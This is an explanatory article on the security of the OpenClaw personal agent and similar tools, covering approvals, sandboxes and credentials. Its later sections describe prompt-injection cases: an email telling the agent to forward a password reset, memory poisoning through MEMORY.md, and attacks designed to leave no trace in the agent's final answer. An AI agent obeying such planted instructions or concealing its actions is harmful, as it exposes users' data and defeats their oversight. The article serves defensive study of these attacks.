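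OpenClaw runs commands without asking by default, and the critics of that choice have the stronger argument when the agent is on a laptop full of personal files. The default is much easier to accept on a spare computer with little on it, although a command may still be able to use any passwords and logins stored there. The project seems uneasy about the default too, since its blog post describes running without prompts as "too blunt as the only good answer for everyday use". But it is keeping the default and promises only to consider a safer one if the new mode proves useful.

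The default also has an odd effect on approvals. According to OpenClaw's *Exec tool*, the model can request a stricter `ask` setting for an individual command, but OpenClaw ignores the request in runs that start from a chat channel if the effective setting is `off`. In those runs, the model can still write "shall I delete this?" and stop, but it can't trigger a formal approval.

### Approval fatigue and the automatic reviewer

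People who see many prompts may start approving them without reading, which is called approval fatigue. It is the strongest practical argument for fewer prompts, but there is little evidence on it for OpenClaw. The blog post contains no figures for how many prompts users receive, how many they approve, or how long they look at them.

The "Proactive check" job runs up to 48 times a day, so one unlisted command in each run could produce up to 48 approval requests a day. Many would be identical, though, and choosing "always allow" once would end the repeats. Users are more likely to tire of approving requests from an agent that keeps writing new commands, as a coding agent does.

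Approval fatigue is also a weak argument for dropping approvals when nobody is watching. With `on-miss` and a fallback of `deny`, an unlisted command doesn't run overnight, even if the owner approves requests carelessly during the day. The drawback is that the task is left unfinished. All of this supports asking less often and about riskier commands, but not removing approvals altogether.

In OpenClaw's new `auto` mode, commands on the allowlist run directly, and a second call to a language model reviews the others. This reviewer receives the command, its arguments, the folder, the names (not the values) of environment variables, the machine it would run on, and an automatic analysis of the command's structure. It can allow the command once, deny it with a reason, or pass it to a person. Requests also go to a person if the review fails or, on the gateway, after three denials in a row. According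 to the original blog post, the reviewer could allow only low-risk commands, but according to the current documentation, it can also allow medium-risk ones.

The list of what the reviewer receives does not include the user's request. A reviewer that sees only the command can tell that deleting a home folder is dangerous, but it has little basis for judging whether the user wanted a particular holiday album deleted. OpenClaw instructs the reviewer to treat everything in the command as untrusted, and refers the case to a person if the command contains text meant to influence the decision. The reviewer uses the same model as the agent unless the operator picks another, so the two may well miss the same problems. `auto` is still clearly an improvement for someone who would otherwise leave prompts off.

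### Keeping the model away from its own settings

These settings would offer little protection if the agent could rewrite them, so OpenClaw puts a guard between the agent's configuration tool and the settings. The guard restricts what the model can change on the owner's behalf, but the owner can still change any setting. A serious flaw in this guard is the subject of *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (GitHub Advisory Database, GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr, May 5, 2026).

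OpenClaw's old safeguard was a denylist of settings that the model was not allowed to change, which developers maintained by hand. The list fell behind as they added settings, so the model could change sensitive ones that were missing from it. These affected command execution, network connections, credential forwarding and the operator's own policy controls. If hostile text had manipulated the model in an owner's session, it could have saved unsafe changes that survived a restart. The advisory rates the severity as high.

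OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.4.23 by replacing the list of forbidden settings with a list of permitted ones. The model may now change only a few settings, mainly for prompts, models and when the agent responds to mentions, and the guard rejects all other changes. If developers add ten settings and forget to update the list, the model can change none of them, whereas under the old rule it could change all ten. The likely result of such an omission is now a complaint that the agent refuses to do something harmless. OpenClaw later corrected one omission of this kind by adding the default model to the permitted list.

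OpenClaw explains the high rating by saying that the model is not a trusted principal, meaning a party whose requests carry their own authority. This is the right principle, but the guard covers only one tool. OpenClaw's trust model treats anyone who can edit the gateway's configuration folder as a trusted operator. An agent that runs shell commands on the gateway's machine, outside a sandbox and with `security` set to `full`, can presumably edit that folder too. So the guard is most useful to operators who have also restricted the shell.

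### What version 2.0 changed about approvals

In earlier versions of OpenClaw, "always allow" could cover more than the operator intended, because an entry might match the program with any arguments. Since version 2.0, a reusable approval can apply to the exact arguments and working folder. If the command runs a script, OpenClaw checks that the script has not changed since the operator reviewed it. The check does not cover everything the script loads while running, so a changed software library can still alter what an approved command does.

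Tighter approvals also mean more requests. Permission to search one folder for one phrase does not extend to another folder or phrase. OpenClaw has reduced the requests from scheduled jobs with standing grants, which let the operator approve a recurring command once and see how often the job has used it. If the operator revokes a grant, the job has to ask again on its next run.

Version 2.0 also lets each session have its own access level: read-only, guarded, workspace or full. Only an administrator can choose full access. Restrictions for a single turn can reduce the session's access but can't increase it. Old sessions keep the previous global settings unless someone chooses a level for them, so a user who upgrades but continues the same ongoing main conversation may see no change in what the agent can do.

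### Sharing a gateway with other people

Version 2.0's shared sessions let several people follow or take part in one conversation with the agent. An administrator can control this by giving each person a role. OpenClaw's *Operator scopes* explains that a role determines whether someone can see, make suggestions in or write to other people's sessions, which agents they can use, and whether their new sessions must run in a sandbox. In the project's example, a maintainer can write in everyone's sessions, while a guest can only view other people's sessions and must work in a sandbox.

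A person gets only the permissions that both their login and their role allow, so an administrator's login with a read-only role can only read. If an administrator changes someone's role, OpenClaw closes that person's connections and applies the new limits when they reconnect. Roles are optional, and if a gateway's administrator never defines any, the gateway has no role limits.

OpenClaw's *Identity and roles* presents roles as a way to organise people who already trust each other, and the trust model states that they are "not tenant isolation". Tenants are people or organisations that share a system and need protection from one another. In an office, a role can hide one colleague's sessions from another in the browser app. But an agent outside a sandbox can by default search the transcripts on the whole gateway, and the second colleague may be able to ask it what they say. All the agents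 also depend on one gateway and its stored logins.

OpenClaw recommends a separate gateway for each tenant when tenants don't trust each other, preferably under separate operating-system accounts or on separate machines. The `openclaw fleet` tool can set up a container for each tenant with its own data, credentials and network, but the project still labels it experimental. Two competing companies need this separation. A household whose members shouldn't see each other's mail probably needs it too, even though its members may think they trust one another.

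### How Docker Agent asks for permission

Docker Agent, an open-source tool from the container company Docker for building and running agents, has similar controls but a more cautious default. According to Docker's *Permissions*, the software first checks rules that deny a tool call, then rules that allow it. If no rule matches, the outcome depends on the session's safety mode. Docker Agent labels some calls as safe, including shell commands such as `ls`, which lists files, and `git status`, which shows changes in a code repository.

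By default, Docker Agent runs read-only tools without asking and requires confirmation for everything else. It would therefore ask before a deletion, but a fresh installation of OpenClaw would not. Docker's `autonomous` mode, formerly also called "yolo", is the closest match to OpenClaw's default. It runs everything except calls that match a few kinds of rule, such as explicit denials. The strictest mode, `restricted`, never prompts. Docker warns that this mode is not a security boundary and recommends a sandbox for isolation.

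The defaults differ partly because the agents are used differently. Someone who starts Docker Agent from a terminal is often there to answer confirmation requests, while an OpenClaw user may be asleep or reading the results on a phone. But a Docker Agent user who is tired of answering can press A at a confirmation request, which switches the session to `autonomous` and turns off nearly all further requests.

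## Where does the agent's code run, and where are its passwords kept?

Once a command has permission to run, the harm it can do depends on which files and logins it can access. By default, OpenClaw runs commands under the same account as the gateway, which on a laptop is usually the owner's. A command meant to clean up the agent's folder can therefore also access the owner's family photos and tax returns.

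The agent's commands start in its workspace, the folder that holds its notes and instruction files, but without a sandbox the shell is not confined to that folder. ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw's Security Boundaries* (2026), another AI-generated summary, describes a test of version 2026.9.3 reported in a blog post. The agent read, changed and deleted files outside its workspace, although it refused one request to create a file there. This result is unsurprising because the test ran without a sandbox.

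### Six places to run an agent

The table assumes ordinary settings and no flaw that lets code break out.

| Where the agent runs | Files within reach | Processes within reach | Network addresses within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own account on a laptop | Nearly everything the user can open, including browser data and saved keys | The user's other programs | The internet, the home network and services on the laptop |
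| A separate account on the same laptop | Its own folder and any files open to all accounts | Its own programs | The same as above |
| A dedicated machine | Whatever the owner copies or synchronises to it | Programs under the agent's account | The internet and usually the home network |
| A container | Its own files and any folders the operator shares with it | Programs in the container | Anything from nothing to the whole internet, depending on the settings |
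| A virtual machine | Its virtual disk and any shared folders | Programs in the virtual machine | Usually the internet and often the home network |
| A rented cloud sandbox | Files sent to it or created there | Programs in the sandbox | Whatever the provider's rules allow, normally without the home network |

Running the agent under a separate user account on the laptop is free and keeps it out of the owner's documents, as long as other accounts cannot open them. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* recommends a separate account whenever the machine is also used for other things or by other people.

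A dedicated machine gives more protection, but its owner can easily undo that by signing in to a personal Apple or Google account, which may bring photos, documents and saved passwords onto the machine. OpenClaw advises keeping personal accounts, password managers and browser profiles off machines that run a company's shared agents. The advice is equally good for a Mac Mini at home.

A container shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with its host, so a flaw in the kernel can let code escape the container. A virtual machine has its own kernel and is harder to escape. In *Information Disclosure*, a developer describes running OpenClaw in a virtual machine whose firewall blocks all outgoing connections except those to listed domains, such as model providers and messaging services. Most home installations are probably less strict.

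Putting the gateway itself in a container can make it easier to attack. An ordinary installation accepts connections only from its own machine, but OpenClaw's container images listen on an exposed address by default. The project tells operators to require authentication in that case.

### OpenClaw's own sandbox

OpenClaw can also leave the gateway where it is and move only the agent's tools into a sandbox, normally a Docker container on the same machine. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* describes three modes:

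- `off`, the default, runs the tools directly on the host.
- `non-main` uses a sandbox for every session except the agent's main one.
- `all` uses a sandbox for every session.

The middle setting protects less than its name suggests, because it sandboxes group chats but not the main session. By default, the main session handles the user's direct messages and the "Proactive check" job. The iPad errand would therefore run on the host, including the step in which the agent opens emails from strangers. An operator who wants to sandbox that step needs the `all` setting.

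By default, commands inside the container have no network access, cannot change the container's system files and do not inherit the gateway's environment variables, where programs often keep keys. All of an agent's sandboxed sessions share one container unless the operator chooses one per session, so files from a group chat may still be there when the agent works on something else.

A mount makes a folder on the host visible inside the sandbox. OpenClaw has three settings for the agent's own workspace. With `none`, the default, the tools get a separate folder and can't see the real workspace. With `ro` they can read the workspace but not change it, and with `rw` they can read and change it. The operator can also mount other folders, and the sandbox's only protection for those is the option to make them read-only. OpenClaw blocks some dangerous mounts, including `.ssh`, where many people keep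 the keys to their servers, and the socket that controls Docker. A program with access to that socket can start a new container with the whole host disk mounted inside it.

The `tools.elevated` setting is designed to let the agent run shell commands outside the sandbox, on the host, while its other tools stay in the container. This is useful for tasks such as restarting a host service. But it means the `all` setting does not guarantee that every command runs in the sandbox, so an operator should check both settings. The command `openclaw sandbox explain` shows which rules apply to a given session.

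The OpenClaw project says its sandbox is "not a perfect security boundary" but limits the damage "when the model does something dumb". TechSpot noted that version 2.0 did not change the default.

Users have practical reasons for leaving the sandbox off. It needs Docker, and someone who installed OpenClaw through the package manager npm must first build the container image. That image lacks Node, which many skills need, and the agent can't install Node or anything else without a network connection. Giving the container Docker's ordinary network access solves the installation problem, but it generally opens the whole internet to the container and removes most of the protection against leaks.

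### Containers first: NanoClaw

NanoClaw's designers assume that "prompt injection eventually succeeds" and that the agent will then act as if the attacker had written its instructions. They therefore try to limit what a fully compromised agent could do. Each active session runs in its own container. This isolation is on by default, whereas OpenClaw users have to turn it on.

NanoClaw also restricts the folders that an operator can add to a container. According to its security documentation, the software mounts no additional folders until the operator writes a list of permitted locations. Even then, it rejects paths that match a built-in list of sensitive names, such as `.ssh`, `.aws`, `.env` and `credentials`. The agent can read its own container settings but can't change them. OpenClaw's guard on its configuration tool has the same purpose but doesn't cover the shell.

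In 2026 Docker announced that NanoClaw could also run inside Docker's micro-VMs, small virtual machines that each have their own kernel. Docker says OpenClaw, by contrast, runs directly on the host without hard boundaries between agents. Docker has a product to sell, but its description is accurate for OpenClaw's default settings.

### A written policy: NemoClaw and OpenShell

NVIDIA's NemoClaw package runs OpenClaw or Hermes Agent inside OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox software. It keeps the agent's existing harness and applies a written policy to it. *Network Policies* lists the folders the sandboxed programs can read or change and the internet hosts they can contact. The programs can read system files and write to a working folder and a temporary folder, but they have no general access to the owner's documents.

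A network rule can name a host, the program that may connect to it, and the kind of request that program may make. Under the baseline policy, for example, only the OpenClaw program can contact the npm registry, and it can download packages but not upload them. The baseline leaves out GitHub and the messaging services, which the operator has to add.

When the agent tries to contact a host that is not in the policy, OpenShell blocks the connection and shows the operator the host, the port and the program responsible. If the operator approves, OpenShell adds the host to the policy for the rest of the session. Otherwise, the connection stays blocked. The operator can change the network rules while the agent runs, but NVIDIA's *Security Best Practices* notes that changing the file rules requires recreating the sandbox.

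A request to approve a host is often easier to judge than a shell command, because the operator doesn't need to understand code. But an operator can't tell from the name alone whether an unfamiliar address belongs to a delivery company's tracking page or to someone collecting stolen files. Approving a familiar host also carries some risk. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Best Practices* warns that every allowed endpoint is a possible route for leaking data. For example, an agent with permission to use GitHub can put a private document in a public repository there.

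NemoClaw offers four tiers of network access during setup. The default, Balanced, adds software repositories and web search to the baseline. The Personal tier is much looser and lets every program in the sandbox connect, without asking for approval, to almost any address on ports 80 and 443, which carry nearly all web traffic. NVIDIA warns that an agent on this tier can send its files to an arbitrary service, and recommends the tier only for trusted prompts and data. An assistant that reads email from strangers doesn't meet that condition, but the name "Personal" might well lead a home user to choose the tier for one.

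### From login to stored file

An agent in any of these places still needs credentials, the pieces of data that prove to a service that a request is authorised. The main types behave differently when someone steals them:

- An OAuth token comes from a login on the service's own page, where the user approves a set of permissions called scopes. The agent never learns the password. An access token usually expires within hours, but a refresh token, which obtains new access tokens, can last for months.
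- An API key is a long string that identifies a paying account, for example with a model provider. It often has no expiry date.
- A browser cookie shows a website that the user has already logged in. Someone who copies it can often use the account without the password or the code from the user's phone.

When a user connects a mail account through OAuth, the mail service sends tokens to the program that made the connection. The program must store them so the user doesn't have to log in again after every restart. It then attaches an access token to each request. The mail service checks that the token is valid and covers the request, but can't tell whether the user, the model or a thief initiated it.

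OpenClaw keeps its credentials in one folder, `~/.openclaw`. The configuration file may contain tokens, a subfolder holds the WhatsApp login, a database holds the OAuth tokens for MCP servers, and each agent has its own database for its model logins. The project advises users to assume that anything in the folder may contain secrets, including the transcripts, which can hold passwords the user pasted into a chat. OpenClaw always removes recognisable secrets from transcripts and logs, but it may miss a password in an ordinary sentence because the password has no distinctive format.

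The recommended file permissions let only the owner's account read the folder. This keeps out other users of the computer, but not the agent's shell commands, which run under the same account, or malware the owner starts by accident.

In February 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, rated OpenClaw's storage of tokens and keys in unencrypted files as a critical threat. According to Pogorelec, the guided setup in version 2.0 begins by scanning the machine for AI logins and API keys that the user already has. This makes connecting accounts less confusing for beginners, but it can also give an experimental agent a key that the user created for something else.

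One remedy is a secret reference, a pointer in the configuration to a credential stored elsewhere, for example in the password manager 1Password. References are optional, and the OpenClaw project warns that they reduce the exposure only after the user has moved every supported credential and removed the plaintext copies. The agent can still read any credentials left in a forgotten `.env` file, which is a plain-text list of settings and keys.

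### Version 2.0's Secret Store

The Secret Store, new in version 2.0, has two levels of access, agent-readable and protected. According to OpenClaw's *Shared secret store and egress proxy*, an agent-readable value goes in plain text to the commands that the agent runs on the gateway's machine, and the agent can print it or send it anywhere. Once a protected value is saved, neither the browser app nor the command line will show it again. The agent can also request a missing credential, which the user types into a masked field. The credential goes directly into the store without entering the conversation or the model's input.

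The store is an unencrypted database file. OpenClaw disclosed this in the release notes, and ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register, lists it among the release's weaknesses.

The missing encryption matters more when someone copies the file, perhaps from an old backup, than when an attacker can already run commands under the gateway's account. An always-on gateway has to restart without anybody typing a password, so the key to an encrypted store would often have to be on the same machine. Full-disk encryption, which OpenClaw recommends, protects a stolen laptop that is switched off, but not a computer that is running. For stronger storage, the project refers users to 1Password or HashiCorp Vault, which keep the secrets outside OpenClaw's database.

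### Using a key without seeing it

A credential broker is a program that uses a secret on the agent's behalf without showing it to the model. OpenClaw's version is a proxy, a program through which the agent's web requests pass. It works like this for an API key:

1. The operator saves the key as a protected secret and names the hosts that may receive it.
2. OpenClaw gives the agent's command a placeholder instead of the key.
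3. The command puts the placeholder in its request, which goes to the proxy.
4. The proxy checks the destination. If the host is on the key's list, the proxy swaps the placeholder for the real key and forwards the request. Otherwise it refuses.

If the agent pastes the placeholder into an email, the recipient gets a useless string. The proxy also rejects requests from a run that has ended. Anthropic recommends brokers for agents built with its software kit, particularly agents that process untrusted content.

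OpenClaw's broker is off by default, and its documentation describes the gaps. An approved service might repeat the key in its response, which would reveal it to the agent. The operator can restrict where ordinary traffic can go, but a command can ignore the proxy and open its own connection. The command would not have the real key, but it could still send out files.

A more awkward limit is that the broker works only for commands that run directly on the gateway's machine. Commands in OpenClaw's sandbox get neither the proxy settings nor the placeholders, so they can't use protected secrets from the store. But unless the operator has restricted it in some other way, a command on the gateway's machine can presumably read the unencrypted database that holds the real keys. OpenClaw's *Secrets* says that hiding a key behind a reference does not stop an agent on the host from reading files, and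 that the sandbox is meant to prevent this. So a shell command can't yet be protected by both the broker and the sandbox. The broker is still worth having because it keeps keys out of prompts, transcripts and accidental messages, but it is much weaker against an agent that an attacker has taken over.

OpenShell avoids this conflict by replacing the placeholder with the real key at the edge of the sandbox. In NemoClaw, the keys for the main model providers stay outside the sandbox, but the agent inside can still use the models. According to OpenClaw, Hermes Agent has an optional proxy that does much the same for tools in Docker containers.

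### Stolen configurations and the Moltbook database

In early 2026, a campaign of malicious skills called ClawHavoc mainly targeted the plaintext `.env` file in OpenClaw's folder, according to *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* by Auth0, which sells login services. Researchers first found 341 malicious skills and later more than 800, about a fifth of the public registry at the time. These figures count skills, not victims, so they are better evidence of what the attackers wanted than of how much they stole.

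In at least one documented theft, reported by the security company Hudson Rock in February 2026, malware copied a victim's OpenClaw files, including the gateway's access token and the private key that identified the device. The malware was collecting files that looked as if they might contain secrets, and the agent's folder contained several. It had no special feature for OpenClaw. A sandbox for the agent's commands would not have helped, because the malware ran outside the sandbox.

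Credentials can also leak from the services that agents log in to. According to Australia's ADM+S Centre, agents can register their own accounts and post on Moltbook, the discussion site for agents. Each agent logs in with a token, and the site keeps a copy. In early February 2026 the security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change Moltbook's database with a key visible in the code of its web pages. The exposed data included about 1.5 million agent tokens, 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents, some of which contained keys for other services. With a token, an outsider could have posted as somebody else's agent. Moltbook fixed the flaw within hours of hearing from Wiz.

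The owners of those agents could have done nothing on their own machines to prevent the exposure. They could only have limited its consequences by giving Moltbook a token that worked nowhere else and keeping other keys out of the agents' messages.

### A mail account in a perfect sandbox

A good sandbox protects the user's machine, but it doesn't make a personal assistant safe, because much of what is worth protecting is in online accounts that the agent has legitimate access to.

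Even together, a sandbox and a credential broker don't prevent an agent from misusing a service it is allowed to use. For example, an agent might run in a flawless virtual machine that has no personal files and can connect only to the user's mail service, while a broker holds the token. If the agent misunderstood a request to clear out old newsletters, it could ask the mail service to delete five years of correspondence. The sandbox would let the request through because the mail service is an approved destination, the broker would attach a valid token, and the mail service would delete the messages. The agent could also leak a contract by forwarding it to a new address. The mail company's own servers would send the contract, so the virtual machine's network limits would not stop it. OpenClaw likewise says that its broker does not "prevent misuse of an authorized service".

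A network policy can help if it distinguishes between kinds of request. NemoClaw lets the operator limit many services to reading, and with a mail service that uses different requests for reading, sending and deleting, such a rule would have blocked both accidents. But this works because it limits what the agent may do in the account. The more direct way is to limit the token itself. Google's Gmail, for example, offers these scopes among others:

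| Gmail scope | Read mail | Send mail | Delete mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| `gmail.readonly` | Yes | No | No |
| `gmail.send` | No | Yes | No |
| `gmail.modify` | Yes | Yes | To the bin only |
| Full access | Yes | Yes | Permanently |

With `gmail.readonly`, the agent can't delete the correspondence or forward the contract by email, regardless of the model's output. It can still find the receipt for the iPad, but it can also read a password reset message. If it has a messaging account, it can send the contents of any email through that account. By default, OpenClaw lets agents with the messaging tool send messages across conversations and services. An operator can restrict them to the current conversation, but then the iPad errand would fail because it goes from Telegram to iMessage.

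Making some accounts read-only removes many of the paths between accounts. If an agent can read all *n* of its accounts but write to only *w*, the number of paths falls from *n*(*n* − 1) to *w*(*n* − 1). With six accounts, two of them writable, that leaves ten paths instead of thirty.

A separate account limits the risk further. The user can give the agent its own mail address and forward only the school's messages to it, so that neither a mistake nor a stolen token can affect the rest of the mail. Organisations do something similar when they give an agent its own identity. But somebody has to decide in advance what to forward, and the agent can't find an iPad receipt that wasn't forwarded. The researcher Shea-Blymyer, quoted in Fortune (2026), considers this trade-off fundamental and says that more access makes such an agent both more interesting and more dangerous.

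The user can cap spending with limits the agent can't change. A $50 prepaid card limits a bad purchase to $50, and a monthly limit at the model provider caps the charges from a stolen API key or an agent stuck in a loop. A user who stops using the agent should revoke its tokens at each service, because deleting the program does not cancel them, and a copy in an old backup may still work.

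## How can an email or web page take control of the agent?

Anyone who knows a person's email address can send text for that person's agent to read. If the text contains an instruction, the agent may carry it out through its connected accounts, and the sender needs neither a password nor a software flaw. Pairing codes and lists of approved senders don't prevent this, because the attacker never messages the agent directly. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* warns operators that the content an agent reads is a threat even if only they can message the agent.

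### Orders and reading matter in one stream

A language model receives a single sequence of tokens. The harness puts the system prompt, the user's request and the text of an opened email into that sequence. Special markers show where each part begins, and developers train their models to give the user's instructions more weight than text from a tool. This makes the model less likely to follow instructions in an email but doesn't rule it out, because nothing outside the model enforces that priority.

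Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models follow instructions in whatever they read and can't reliably judge an instruction by its source. He named prompt injection after SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model has no such separation.

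Better labels would not solve this problem, because even to find a receipt, the agent has to understand what each email means, including any requests in it. Many of those requests are genuine. For example, a user may well want the agent to act when the school writes "please return the form by Friday". An agent that ignored every request it read would be safer but much less useful.

### A hostile message among the receipts

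Suppose the agent searches the mailbox for "iPad" to answer the brother's question. One result is an attacker's email that mentions an iPad and contains an instruction to forward the user's latest password reset email to an outside address.

The harness opens the message, adds its text to the context and calls the model again. If the model ignores the instruction, the errand continues as normal. If it follows the instruction, it outputs one call to find the reset email and another to send it, and the harness executes both like any other valid calls. The model can then return to the errand, open the real receipt and answer the brother.

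The table follows the safeguards through this run.

| Safeguard | What it does here | Does it stop the forwarding? |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted senders | Checks the user's Telegram message | No, the hostile text arrives through the mail tool |
| Markers around the email | Label its text as untrusted | Only if the model heeds them |
| The model's training | Makes it less likely to obey | Often, but not reliably |
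| Argument check | Confirms that the call has the right fields | No, the call is well formed |
| Tool policy | Blocks the tools that the operator has denied | Only if the operator has denied sending mail |
| Exec approval | Checks shell commands | No, the mail tool doesn't use the shell |
| Sandbox | Limits files and network addresses | No, the mail service is an approved destination |
| Read-only mail token | Makes the mail service refuse to send | Yes, but the agent could use a messaging account |
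| Approval of each outgoing message | Shows the user the recipient and text | Yes, if the user reads them |

The user may never notice that an email or web page has taken control of the agent. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which an attack generally had to cause a harmful action and leave no trace of it in the agent's final answer. Participants produced 8,648 successful attacks. The record of tool calls would have revealed the attacks, but such records are long and few people read them.

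An attack can also do harm without sending anything, so blocking outgoing mail would not stop every attack. In one of the competition's scenarios, a user asks the agent to summarize urgent emails, and a hostile message contains instructions to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison calls the combination that makes data theft possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker has little to steal from an agent without private data, would find it hard to manipulate one that reads only trusted text, and can't receive data from one that has no way to send it.

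Personal agents usually have all three because a single mail account holds private messages, receives mail from strangers and can send replies. Adding a browser or a messaging service creates more ways for malicious instructions to get in and private data to get out. The school-email agent described earlier is an exception if it can read only the school's messages and write only to its owner. An attacker who injects an instruction then has almost no private data to steal and no way to receive it.

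An agent can leak data in ways that are hard to recognise, such as loading an image from an address that contains the data or giving the user a link to click. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* collects several cases from commercial products. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send email to the user's own inbox without approval. Those emails could contain images from outside sites, so opening an email could pass data to an attacker. Anthropic had limited the web tool in its Claude chat to addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, with an exception for links on pages the tool had already opened. A researcher used the exception to build a website that revealed a user's name, home city and employer through the links Claude followed. Anthropic then removed the exception.

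Willison considers an agent's ability to send data out the easiest of the three to restrict. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT limits outgoing network requests with fixed rules, rather than relying on a model to identify unsafe ones. Hostile text can still distort ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's head of security said the mode was "not meant for everyone" because it gives up some functions. The same restriction would remove even more from a personal assistant, since people install one partly to send messages for them.

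### Instructions that outlast the session

A successful injection can also affect later sessions. If the agent can write to its own folder, hostile text can get it to save a false preference in MEMORY.md, which OpenClaw loads into every new session. The instruction then appears among the agent's own notes about its user, which the model would normally be right to follow, rather than in a stranger's email.

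This is called memory poisoning. Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026), in *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, note that its influence can last long after the original source has disappeared, so deleting the email doesn't help. Ying and colleagues give the example of a planted preference for running a certain script whenever a particular web domain comes up, which might do nothing for weeks and then take effect during an unrelated task. They describe the preference as an entry in a vector database, which a program searches by meaning, but OpenClaw's main long-term memory is a text file that the user can at least open and read.

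OpenClaw's other stored text creates similar risks. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* that persistent sessions can carry injected content across time, channels and users. Because channels share one conversation by default, an instruction that the agent read during a Telegram errand can still be in the context when the user writes from WhatsApp the next day. Even after a reset, the instruction can return through the daily notes.

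Scheduled jobs can also keep feeding the injection to the model. If a manipulated agent can edit the scratch note of the "Proactive check", the planted instruction reaches the model up to 48 times a day without another message from the attacker. A user who suspects an injection should check the list of jobs and their notes as well as the memory files. Making the agent's folder read-only would protect the files in it, but it would also stop the agent from saving genuine preferences there.

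### Why stopping 99 percent of attacks is not enough

Suppose each hostile message has the same probability *p* of success and the outcomes are independent. All *n* messages fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Success rate per message | 10 messages | 100 messages | 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
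| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |

A defence that stops 99 percent of hostile messages will probably let at least one through if the agent receives 100 of them. To keep that risk below 5 percent, the defence could miss only about 0.05 percent of hostile messages. Willison calls 99 percent "a failing grade" in application security for this reason.

The number *n* counts only hostile messages, and most people probably receive few messages written to manipulate an agent. But sending them costs almost nothing, and many thieves would not care whose agent they manipulated. An attacker could also send one message to each of a hundred people with similar agents, and at *p* = 1 percent would again have a 63 percent chance of at least one success.

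The weakest assumption is that the attempts are independent. If an attacker sends the same agent a hundred copies of one message and the model ignores the first, it will probably ignore most of the others, so the real risk is below 63 percent. Varied messages fit the formula better. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, which had about 272,000 attempts in total, later attempts against each model worked about as often as earlier ones. Those attackers knew the exact action they had to cause and, unlike an ordinary sender of email, could see the earlier conversation.

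Planted notes increase the number of attempts, *n*, without further effort from the attacker. If the model followed an instruction in a scratch note in only 1 percent of runs, there would be a 38 percent chance of it following the instruction at least once in a day of 48 independent runs.

### When attackers adapt

An attacker who learns from failures does not have a fixed *p*. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed that adaptive attacks could get past twelve published defences, most of them more than 90 percent of the time, although the defences had looked strong against fixed attacks.

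Current models resist much better, but strong attackers still sometimes succeed. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), 16 cooperating agents searched for text that would make a model call an unrelated tool. The study used harmless actions as targets and switched off the defences outside the model. When the attacking agents ran on weaker versions of Google's Gemini, Gemini 4 Argon withstood 150 attempts in all 100 scenarios. When they ran on Gemini 4 Argon itself, they succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 within 320. At a constant success rate per attempt, the second figure would have been only about 26. The attackers may have been learning as they went, though 100 scenarios are too few to be sure.

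Attackers rarely see how a victim's agent responds to an email, but anyone can install OpenClaw, connect it to a popular model and run this kind of search in private. The victim might then receive a single message that has already worked many times on a similar agent. These private tests are imperfect because the attacker still doesn't know the victim's instruction files, memory or tool settings.

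### Labels and detectors

OpenClaw wraps outside content in labels that mark it as untrusted. It also removes text that imitates the role markers of common self-hosted models, since a forged marker could make part of an email look like a new message from the user or the system. Operators can turn off the wrapping for Gmail and for scheduled jobs, but OpenClaw recommends this only for short, isolated debugging. The labels add only a few tokens and don't make the agent less useful, so there is little reason to leave them out, though they work only if the model treats the labeled content as untrusted.

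A detector is a separate program or model that looks for injections and removes or flags them before the agent reads the text. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against both fixed attacks and attacks that another model rewrote over six rounds. A detector called PIGuard stopped all the fixed attacks on an agent using the older model GPT-4o-mini, but 28 percent of the rewritten ones succeeded. PIGuard and a similar detector also cut the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half on every model, because they removed harmless text that the agent needed. A newer model would probably obey fewer of the injections that the detector misses, but it would still lack the harmless text that the detector removed.

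Vague requests were the most dangerous. On the same agent, rewritten attacks got past PIGuard 17 percent of the time when the user had specified the action and all its details, and 54 percent of the time when the user had asked for something like "do all the tasks on my to-do list". A hostile instruction can pass as another item on such a list, so it doesn't stand out to the detector. This is a problem for personal agents, because a scheduled check for anything that needs attention is an extremely vague request.

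### Stronger models

OpenClaw calls the choice of model the "first and cheapest layer" of defence and recommends the latest and best model for any agent with tools. A better model doesn't make the agent less useful, but it may cost more and reduce privacy. Kurakin and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Argon withstood 150 attempts by the strongest attacker in 87 of 100 scenarios, while three models with downloadable weights, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each did so in at most 5. A user who runs such a model at home to keep mail away from a provider may make the agent much easier for strangers to control.

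Developers can also train a model to resist injections. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated attacker to produce varied training examples. Adaptive attacks then succeeded about 3 to 4 percent of the time on average, and the models kept most of their usefulness. This is a good result for training alone, but if each hostile message had an independent 3 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 would succeed is about 95 percent. Users of a hosted model also have to wait for its provider to do the training.

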